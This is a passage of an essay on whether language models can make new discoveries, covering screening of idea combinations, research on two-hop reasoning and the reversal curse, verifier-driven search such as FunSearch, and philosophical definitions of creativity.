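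A more serious problem is that the databases contain only published papers, so they leave out failed attempts. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) quotes an earlier finding by Schilling and Green that unusual combinations vary more in performance, with more bad results as well as more good ones. As an invented example, suppose researchers write 1,000 papers with surprising combinations, of which journals accept 100 and 50 become hits. They also write 1,000 ordinary papers, of which journals accept 600 and 60 become hits. Among published papers, the hit rate is 50% for the surprising ones and 10% for the ordinary ones. Among all the papers written, the rates are 5% and 6%, so the ordinary papers were slightly more likely to become hits. Nobody knows the real numbers. The citation studies make it likely that some distant combinations are very valuable, but they don't show that a typical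 one is worth trying.

### Finding the good pairs

Anyone who searches for new combinations has to separate the few valuable ones from the many failures. Ten thousand concepts, far fewer than science contains, form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can list in moments. Suppose that one pair in 100,000 is valuable, or about 500 in total. Suppose also that every pair goes through a screening test, which could be a person's judgment, a program or an experiment, and that the test catches 90% of the valuable pairs and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. About 450 valuable pairs and 500,000 worthless ones would pass, or roughly one valuable pair in every 1,100. One person would need about 40 working years to check the pairs that passed, at ten minutes per pair.

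If *v* is the share of pairs that are valuable, *c* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of worthless pairs that it wrongly passes, then the valuable share of what it passes is

*vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*).

Because *v* is so small, the error rate *f* affects the quality of the list far more than anything else does. The table changes only *f*.

| Worthless pairs wrongly passed | Valuable pairs passed | Worthless pairs passed | Valuable share |
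|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 500,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 450 | 50,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 450 | 5,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 450 | 500 | about 1 in 2 |

Other improvements do much less. A judge that caught every valuable pair but still passed 1% of the rest would add only 50 valuable pairs to a list of half a million. Doubling the number of concepts would produce four times as many pairs, both valuable and worthless, in the same proportion. But a second judge with the same error rates would help a great deal if the two made their mistakes independently. Together they would pass about 405 valuable pairs and 5,000 worthless ones. They would achieve less if they shared the same training and biases.

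In this example, the difficulty lies in judging pairs, since generating them takes almost no effort. The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed that language models search for links among their stored facts in the background, and this would face the same difficulty. But the result depends on how rare valuable pairs are. If one pair in 1,000 were valuable, the original judge would produce a list with one good pair in 12, which a research group could reasonably work through.

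A searcher can also make progress by starting with more promising candidates. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas, which form 3,353,896 possible sets of three. One program scored how well the ideas in each set fit together, and another scored how likely existing researchers were to think of the combination. The researchers kept the 300 sets that best combined good fit with low likelihood.

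To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues generated and scored candidate combinations using only work published before 2025, then selected less than 1% of them. Combinations that appeared in papers during 2025 were found in this selection at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, the rate was only 3.24 times chance, even when the scoring favoured ideas that researchers were unlikely to have. The programs were much better at anticipating research that people were already close to doing than strictly novel combinations. The test also does not show that a combination was valuable, only that it appeared in a paper.

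The conclusion reverses when a judge makes almost no mistakes. When the judge is a proof checker, bad proofs do little harm, and the bottleneck becomes producing one that works. Medicine has no such checker, and the Albany researchers needed 32 patients and 17 weeks to test one pair, without settling the question. Testing all 500,000 pairs on the first judge's list in trials of that size would take 16 million patients.

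## Why a model can know two facts and miss the link between them

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked why language models, which he said had memorised most of what people have written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the question in early 2025 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Dwarkesh's Question*, which reported that Patel had heard no good answers. In 2023 Cowen had quipped, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

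No such person exists, so nobody can check what they would notice. In Swanson's cases, both halves of a medical argument were in print before anyone joined them, so access to the facts was not enough for people either. Still, millions of people were using these models, and some of them should have come across a discovery.

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke rejects the sceptics' argument that a program trained to predict text can only reshuffle what it has read, since people also make new ideas out of old ones. Two other explanations he considers are that big ideas come from experiments, which a chatbot cannot run, and that nobody has yet built the right software around the models. The writer Gwern Branwen suspects that models, unlike people, cannot learn from experience or think without being prompted. Researchers have directly tested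 a simpler possibility, that a model may store two facts but never combine them.

### Joining two facts

Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ's spouse is Hay, and from another that Hay's birthplace is Showing. To name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it has to retrieve "Hay" and then use it to retrieve "Showing". This is the A to B to C pattern of literature-based discovery. If the model writes out its reasoning, "Hay" becomes part of its context and the second step is easy. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps while computing a single token.

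That computation passes through a fixed series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, the computation has already passed the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse. If facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, so a model with no other difficulty should get about half of such questions right.

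In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether models could combine facts they had learned separately. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers before. They then trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the facts. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models could recall each of those facts, and they answered most two-step questions about them correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

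The researchers then trained one model, Llama 3, to store the first fact of each chain in its lower layers and the second in higher ones. It still failed to link them, so the order of storage was not the only problem. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but in an internal form that it can't use to look up more facts. Once the model has written "Hay" down, it can read the name like any other word.

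Models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. In one version, the researchers taught Llama 3 the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked about the languages' creators. Across all the tests of this kind, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, but it answered roughly 20% correctly.

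Later models are better at this, but each extra step still lowers accuracy a lot. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%.

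Answering these questions is also easier than making a discovery, because the person who wrote the question already knew how the facts were linked. The model can tell from the question about Tesla which two facts to look up. But a doctor who asks what might help with Raynaud's disease doesn't mention blood thickness or fish oil, so the model could start from any of the hundreds of other things it has learned about the disease.

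### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who starts from Raynaud's disease also has to use one of the facts backwards. The fish-oil papers reported that the oil thins blood, but the searcher has to get from thinner blood to something that causes it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that models can be surprisingly bad at this. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. It then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Exact descriptions are harder to reproduce than names, but GPT-3 also failed when the answer was a name. After training on sentences that began with the name, it could not produce the name from the description, and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

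GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because OpenAI trained GPT-4 to protect people's privacy.

The cause seems to be the way developers train most models, since other methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which greatly improved their results on such tasks. Models can also easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. A model with both sets of papers in its prompt could therefore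 make Swanson's connection more easily than one that had only been trained on them.

### Piecing together scattered evidence

Models can sometimes combine many facts during training without being asked to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five mystery places with labels such as "City 50337". No single document identified a mystery place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The trained models could often say, without any written reasoning, that City 50337 was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or described a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs alone.

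This is much closer to noticing something than answering a two-step question is. But each mystery place had about 5,000 training examples, all with the same label, whereas Swanson's argument was based on 59 articles that used different vocabularies. The ability was also unreliable, especially for more complicated patterns, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

The experiment also shows that putting facts in the context is not always enough. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning, it did worse than the models they had trained and essentially failed on three of the five tasks. Context is most useful when someone has already picked out the few facts that matter, or when the model can write out its reasoning about them.

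### A loop that daydreams

If two facts have to be in the context together, one solution is to keep putting pairs of them there. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), proposes a program that does this in the background:

1. It draws two ideas at random from a store.
2. It asks a model to look for a link that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem or a possible new hypothesis.
3. It asks a second model, the critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
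4. It adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other ideas.

Gwern bases the loop on the thoughts that come to people in the shower or on a walk, long after they have stopped working on a problem. The fourth step makes up for the model's inability to learn. Gwern compares a model with fixed weights to a person who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. The store serves as the model's memory. It also keeps the search from running out of pairs to try, because each new idea can be paired with all the old ones, as in Weitzman's model. The loop can combine three ideas in two stages if one of the pairs is interesting enough to keep.

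The search is expensive because nearly all pairs are worthless. By analogy with people, Gwern guesses that background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for. At that rate, a user who now pays $20 a month would have to pay about $400 more a month for an occasional insight, possibly on an unrelated subject. Restricting the search to the user's interests would be cheaper, but might exclude the distant connections that make the search worthwhile. Gwern therefore expects most companies to sell fast models that don't daydream. A few might pay for the search themselves and train cheaper models on the results. Competitors would find those results hard to copy by questioning the models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

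The figure of 20 is only a guess, and the proposal assumes that the critic can recognise a good idea. Gwern argues that judging is easier than creating, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to think of one. That is true of puns, but Swanson and Smalheiser needed a lot of expertise to recognise a good medical link. Even a critic that was rarely wrong could accept so many bad ideas that the good ones would be hard to find.

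*Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* describes Goedecke's attempts to build such a loop with several models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. To draw ideas at random, he repeatedly asked for a fact, but he kept getting the same few, so he collected lists of 20 facts from one discipline after another. The links the models suggested were mostly vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might suggest touch screens that use "the networked nature of mycelium", with no workable idea of what that would mean. Filling the context with poetry and unrelated facts made no difference. Goedecke also couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in subjects he didn't know.

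The results improved when he limited the ideas to mechanisms and gave the program a specific problem that he understood well. It then produced a few promising ideas that were new to him, though he doesn't claim they were new to everyone. These changes helped because he gave up part of the plan and had a person choose the problem and judge the answers, as with Arrowsmith.

### Facts seen once, and facts never seen

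Two papers from November 2026 looked at how a model's training data affects the novelty of its ideas. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and ten of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, *μ*, indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model will give to statements it has never seen.

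Most unseen statements are false, and a model that produces them is hallucinating. But discoveries must also come from this group. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that there is a frontier of plausible unseen statements, each with a chance of being true between *α* and *β*. If *ρ* is the share of the model's unseen probability that goes to hopeless statements instead, and if some small error terms are ignored, the probability *D* that the model produces a discovery satisfies

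*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* ≤ *D* ≤ *βμ*.

For example, if *μ* is 0.2, *α* is 0.1, *β* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.5, then *D* lies between 0.01 and 0.1. A model that explores the frontier cannot avoid mistakes. If one frontier statement in ten is true, the model will produce about nine falsehoods for each discovery.

To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models to propose materials. Each question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and the model had to give the exact formula. The training materials came from a public database as it stood in November 2024, and the test materials first appeared in it by September 2025. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once:

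| Training examples with a one-off combination | Test materials found in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 27.8% |

Most of the gain came in the second half of the range. Success also rose in a second task, where models proposed changes to DNA sequences. The effect persisted when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed, so greater variety in the training data doesn't explain it. But it disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, which made the model's confidence less accurate.

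The "discoveries" in this experiment were materials that people had already recorded. Counting only exact matches may also have excluded other formulas that would have met the requirements. The models learned from thousands of examples of the task they had to perform. Training on DNA alone did not help with materials, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding links between distant fields. It does suggest that training a model repeatedly on the same well-known facts has a drawback.

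D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, went further and removed knowledge of a whole topic. They trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch on data that excluded one subject, such as dental hygiene. Training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch would have cost too much, so they continued training existing ones on filtered data until the models had largely forgotten the subject. Each model then proposed 32 solutions to each of three problems in the subject it didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a mentor, developed the proposals, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored them for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

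The ordinary small model suggested ideas such as a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The one trained without text about dental hygiene suggested a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue to clean the teeth. Its ideas scored higher for novelty and lower for feasibility, but the mentor's revisions removed the difference in feasibility. The forgetful 7-billion-parameter models also scored higher for novelty on dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, a way of designing neural networks by imitating evolution. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it didn't know the subject worked less well.

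Ignorance didn't help when the subject was too hard for the model. The smallest models gained nothing on neuroevolution, and the larger ones gained nothing on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. A language model gave all the scores, and nobody built or tested the inventions. The mentor also knew the subject, so the study doesn't show that a system does better with less knowledge overall. It supports having an outsider propose ideas and an expert develop them, much like the teams and outsiders in the citation studies.

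Uzunoglu and colleagues counted exact correct answers, while D'Ambrosio and colleagues had a model rate how unusual the proposals were, so the two papers don't necessarily disagree about whether knowledge helps. A proposal such as the tongue stone can be very original even if it would clean teeth badly.

### Searching against a verifier

A model can avoid some of these difficulties by reasoning in writing. Suppose it can list 20 facts about Raynaud's disease and 20 further things connected with each, which makes 400 paths. At 50 tokens per path, it could write them all out in 20,000 tokens, a manageable length for a reasoning model. Fish oil might well be on the list, but the model would still have to recognise it among the other 399, and there is no quick way to check a medical idea.

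In mathematics, a program can often do the checking. An early example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a 2023 system that Uzunoglu and colleagues cite for its new mathematical constructions. One of its problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of different strings of *n* digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three of the strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. Four is the maximum for two digits, but with eight digits there are 6,561 strings to choose from and nobody knows the maximum.

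In FunSearch, people write the program that builds the set. It goes through the strings in some order and adds each one unless it would break the rule. The model writes only the short function that sets the order. The system then runs the program, counts the strings in the resulting set and stores the function with that count as its score. For the next attempt, it prompts the model with some of the better functions to write an improved version. After many rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 for strings of eight digits, when the largest known set had 496.

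This is close to Gwern's loop, except that the critic uses a count rather than an opinion. The stored functions serve as memory, although the model's weights never change. The model also doesn't have to see in one step why a function works, because any useful part of it reappears in the context, where later attempts can build on it.

AlphaEvolve applies the same method to whole programs instead of one short function, so it can work on a wider range of problems. It can also change the search procedure, which people had to write for FunSearch. Both systems need a score that rewards partial progress. For example, a set of 500 scores higher than one of 496 and gives the next round something to improve, whereas a nearly correct proof may get no credit. For proofs, a system can instead work towards smaller intermediate results that the proof checker can accept one at a time.

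Goedecke had objected that a model with a verifier is too much like random search. A random number generator attached to a program that recognises primes would find primes, but nobody would call the generator clever. This is a fair point about primes, which are common (near one billion, about one whole number in 21 is prime). Good cap sets are far rarer. A random choice of 512 strings would break the rule about 3,400 times on average, so guessing at random would be hopeless. But the rest of the system also deserves some of the credit. The program written by people prevents every violation, and the scoring picks out the few good functions from many bad ones. The model contributes guesses that are much better than random, in a form that the system can improve.

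### How far mathematics answers the question

By December 2026, Patel's claim that models had made no discoveries was out of date, at least in mathematics, where they had helped solve several famous open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what people have written. They are also evidence against the idea that fixed weights rule out discovery, since a model can keep intermediate results in its context or in files.

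These cases lend some support to Cowen's quip. People asked the models about particular problems, paid for long searches and had proof checkers to test the results. The models didn't have to notice a connection while doing something else, which Patel expected a well-read person to do.

The explanation that models need experiments has become more plausible. Goedecke doubted it because mathematics needs no laboratory, yet he knew of no interesting mathematical results from language models when he was writing. Such results now exist, and models have had their clearest successes in mathematics, where they can check their work without physical experiments. Patel's own example was a medical cure, which people would still have to test in a trial if a model proposed one.

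## What creativity is and whether a machine can have it

Even if a system made the discovery that Patel asked for, people might not all agree that it was creative. Most psychologists hold that a creative idea must be both original and effective, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition in a 2012 article. Other writers use the terms "new" and "valuable" instead. A string of random letters is almost certainly new and a correct multiplication table is valuable, but neither is creative. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* observes that the standard definition has relatively wide support, but researchers still disagree considerably about what creativity is.

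The definition leaves open who an idea has to be new to. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes personal novelty, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had it before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a creative idea in the personal sense, but a scientific discovery has to be historically new. Boden thinks research on the mind should concentrate on personal novelty, because the same mental processes produce an idea whether or not someone else had it first.

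Some definitions also require surprise. Patent offices apply a similar test when they reject inventions that would be obvious to a person skilled in the field. Boden mentions a patent from the 1980s for a three-dimensional silicon chip designed by an AI program, so AI passed this test long before language models existed.

### Boden's three kinds

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what the rules of an accepted theory or style allow. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, dropped the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and proposed that benzene is a ring. Chemists then spent many years exploring the compounds that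 his ring made conceivable.

There is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something new. Boden suggests counting small changes as exploration, but someone must still judge which changes are small. She also points out that transformation is rare. Even Crick and Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring.

In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for computers, although it is the easiest for people, because choosing the interesting combinations takes a huge stock of general knowledge. When Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve, readers have to know that people mend clothes by knitting and that sleep relieves worry. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, used rules for nine types of joke and a network of over 30,000 linked words. It could produce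 riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."

Language models now have much of the knowledge that those programs lacked, and can easily explain Macbeth's line. But choosing is still difficult, as Goedecke found with his fungi and touch screens.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a program prints random strings from a keyboard with 30 characters, and one of them turns out to be the proof of an important new theorem. If the proof is 60 characters long, which is far shorter than most, the chance of printing it on any one attempt is

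1 / 30⁶⁰ ≈ 1 / (4 × 10⁸⁸).

If a program that prints random text produced a new and valuable proof, the proof would meet the standard definition of creativity. Most people would still deny that the program was creative, because it was just as likely to print nonsense, or a false proof of the opposite. We could exclude the program by adding a condition about how the idea came about, or by judging a system by everything it produces rather than by its best result, a test the random generator would fail. Someone also has to pick the proof out of the gibberish, and that person would deserve most of the credit.

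Independent rediscovery raises the opposite problem, because an excellent process may produce something already known. A family of programs called BACON, which researchers began developing in the 1970s, rediscovered several laws of physics from experimental data. One was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. The program first looked for a constant or a straight-line relationship, and tried ratios and products only if it found neither. The table shows how this works for three planets, with distances and times relative to the Earth's.

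| Planet | Distance *D* | Time *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (*D*) and its orbital period (*P*) rise together, so the program BACON divides one by the other. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. This rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This law was new to the program, though Kepler had published it in 1619. Boden therefore credits BACON with personal novelty but, for most of its results, not historical novelty.

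Personal novelty is much harder to establish for a language model than for BACON. BACON had only the numbers that its programmers supplied, while a language model may have already read the answer. When GPT-5 produced solutions to the Erdős problems, people thought they were new until somebody found the sources.

A famous move in the board game Go was new, and the process that produced it was far from random. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players would normally have considered too high. Some commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind had trained the program first on human games and then through play against itself. The part of the program that predicted human moves put the chance of a human playing this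 one at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search through possible continuations indicated that the move was good.

Move 37 was new, valuable and surprising. Although it broke the conventions of good play, it was exploratory because it left the rules of Go unchanged. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. Anyone who calls Lee's move creative but not AlphaGo's needs a reason other than the moves themselves.

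### Do models only recombine what they have read?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The modern version of her argument is that everything a language model writes comes from its training data, and that rearranging existing material is not creation.

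Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 by asking how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they were taught, or from following well-known principles. He also said that machines often surprised him. He thought people expect no surprises from a machine because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The axioms of arithmetic, for example, fit on a page, but mathematicians have spent centuries working out their consequences.

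Boden accepts that a computer can do only what its program enables, but the programmer doesn't necessarily choose the results. The painter Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, described himself as a first-class colourist and AARON as a world-class one.

The first premise doesn't specify what the model rearranges. If the model rearranges letters or tokens, the premise is true but doesn't rule out new theories, because any theory written in English is an arrangement of the same 26 letters. If the model can rearrange only whole ideas, that would be a real restriction, but the claim needs evidence. The second premise would then be doubtful too, because Harvey combined two existing ideas and few people would deny that he was creative.

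People do have an advantage over a model trained only on text, since they can observe the world and find out that they were wrong. A verifier gives a model some of this advantage. Suppose that a model writes the 60-character proof once in every 1,000 attempts, and a proof checker picks it out. Finding the proof among all possible strings takes

log₂(30⁶⁰) ≈ 294 bits

of information, or the answers to 294 yes-or-no questions. Finding it among the model's attempts takes only log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. On this rough measure, the model contributes 284 bits and the checker 10. The checker's share is small, but it comes from the rules of logic instead of from anything people wrote about the problem. Reinforcement learning can then build this information into the model's weights, so that the next search starts from a better position.

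AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go from the rules and from playing against itself, with no human games to recombine. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later favored some that people had not used. This is strong evidence against the claim that machines can only rearrange human ideas, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

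The case is less clear for language models, because they do start from human text. FunSearch's record cap set cannot have been in the training data, but the model found it with short functions made of ordinary programming steps. A result whose main idea specialists could not trace to earlier work would be better evidence against the argument. So would a model rediscovering something after training only on text written before people discovered it.

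### Can models go beyond the range of their data?

Statisticians call filling the gaps between known cases interpolation, and going beyond them extrapolation. Many sceptics believe that models can only interpolate. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, turn this belief into a definition. They argue that a language model cannot reliably perform a task if at least one of these conditions holds:

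1. The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. The task depends on causes that the statistical patterns in the training data do not capture.
3. The task needs information that first became available after training.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

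The researchers tested the idea on an electrical short circuit with diodes, components that limit the voltage. They measured a real circuit and asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write programs that would generate such measurements. The real voltage settled at about 0.7 to 1 volt. Given only basic facts about the circuit, the model wrote a program that generated voltages of around 2.5 and 5 volts, the same as the power supplies. Given the full experimental procedure, it wrote a program that kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, and the voltage tended to fall as the current rose, which is impossible in an ordinary resistor. The noise was also wrong. Successive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47 in one real circuit but 0.05 in the data generated without the procedure.

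These are real errors, but one of the paper's main findings is much weaker. In the generated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current almost exactly, whereas the laboratory data contained small discrepancies. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the model had not treated voltage and current as independent measurements. But they had instructed it to compute the resistance, and dividing one column by the other leaves no discrepancy, however noisy the columns are. In their appendix, they describe the typical program as adding independent noise to both voltage and current.

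The task also has little to do with discovery. An engineer who had never built the circuit could not invent authentic measurements of it either, so the third condition applies equally to people. A better test of creativity would be to have the model design the circuit or explain its readings. Kimuya and colleagues do not claim that language models can never generate new data, and they suggest connecting the models to physical simulators.

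The condition about the convex hull has a more general problem. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that almost every new case lies outside the hull when the data have many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it is beyond the known range in even one dimension. Suppose that a new case has a 99% chance of being within range on any one measure, and that the measures are independent. The chance that it is within range on all of them is 37% for 100 measures and less than 1% for 500. The hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so the chance of being inside the hull is lower still.

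Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* old ones approaches 0 if *N* is below

2^(*d*/2) / *d*,

and approaches 1 if *N* is above it. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. They also checked photographs from ImageNet, a collection with over a million training images, using the features that an image-recognition network computes from them. With ten of these features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

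*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* likewise found test images well outside the hull, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the theoretical point. Networks still classify new images very well, so being outside the hull does not make success impossible.

Sceptics answer, with good reason, that a point outside the hull in one space can be inside it in a space with fewer dimensions. For example, a flat triangle joining three cities on a globe passes underground, so a town between them lies outside their hull in three dimensions, but on a map the town is inside the triangle. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for a similar lower-dimensional space in small image-recognition networks. He took the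 128 numbers that these networks compute just before giving an answer, and trained a second network to compress them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to the training images also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

So the first condition means little until someone specifies the space. Models routinely succeed outside the hull in the raw data, but many new cases may be inside it in a compressed space. A new proof could also be inside it, since combining known methods in a new way might count as interpolation. The experiments on both sides used images, so they don't settle the question for language.

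A fair test would fix the measure of distance in advance, then compare a model's results on problems near its training data with its results on problems far from it. If the model did about as well on the distant problems, that would count against the argument. Without such a measure, a defender can claim that any problem a model solves was inside the hull. Kimuya and colleagues make their claim even harder to refute by requiring anyone who says that a model has crossed the horizon to show that the model's design has fundamentally changed.

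### Does creativity need a creator with purposes?

Because of cases like the random generator, some philosophers think a creative product needs the right kind of maker. Berys Gaut argues that a creative act involves purpose, understanding and judgment, which excludes lucky accidents and purely mechanical searches. Geological forces can make a new and beautiful crystal without being creative. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes also hold that a creative thing has to come from an agent who deserves credit for it. Lindsay Brainard also requires curiosity, meaning a desire to know or understand something. She argues that current AI systems have neither agency nor curiosity, and so lack the kind of creativity we value in people.

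Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to make most future discoveries. The argument concerns the process, whereas a patient taking a new drug cares about the product. Boden (2000), in *Computer models of creativity*, agreed with readers who thought computers could not really be creative, but said this was a philosophical question with no bearing on the psychology of creativity. By 2009 she called the question unanswerable for now, because it depends on disputes about meaning, consciousness and who belongs to the moral community.

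One can also question whether machines fail all the conditions. AlphaGo compared move 37 with alternatives and estimated the chance of winning, so the move was no accident. AlphaGo also had a goal, although people gave it that goal. It is harder to say whether it understood Go. As for curiosity, researchers have built programs that earn a reward for reaching situations they predict badly, and these programs explore without further instructions. Brainard could reply that seeking a reward for novelty is different from wanting to know.

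The philosophical argument already allows that machines may produce new and valuable things, so no discovery by a machine could refute it. Only evidence about how a system works could do that, such as signs that it had lasting aims of its own and sought explanations for their own sake. The argument also suggests that if curiosity leads people to good problems, systems without it should depend on people to tell them what to work on. That prediction would be wrong if a system left without instructions regularly chose problems that specialists thought worth solving.

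### Do models ever question the question?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote about choosing questions in a 2025 essay on what he called the Einstein AI model. He had excelled as a student by giving the answers his teachers expected, and was disappointed to find that this made him a mediocre researcher. He argues that breakthroughs come from people who doubt what everyone else believes, as Copernicus did. But developers train and test their models on questions with known answers. He concludes that the resulting models will be like excellent students, filling gaps in current knowledge without overturning any of it.

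BACON illustrates Wolf's complaint. It found Kepler's law after people gave it the right two columns of numbers and told it to look for a simple formula. Boden acknowledges the objection that the greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe nature.

Wolf sets a very high standard, though. Boden uses the computer scientist Seymour Papert's phrase "the superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of dismissing AI because it can't match the greatest minds. Most scientists never overturn a theory, and many are creative. Even if Wolf is right, his argument doesn't rule out combinational and exploratory creativity in AI, and these account for most of science.

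He is partly right about training, since imitating human text and pleasing human raters both favour accepted opinion. In the nineteenth century, doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and a model trained to please those doctors would have learned to disagree with him. A verifier removes some of this pressure. AlphaGo, for example, got no reward for playing as people expected. But a verifier only checks answers to a question that has already been chosen, and a proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

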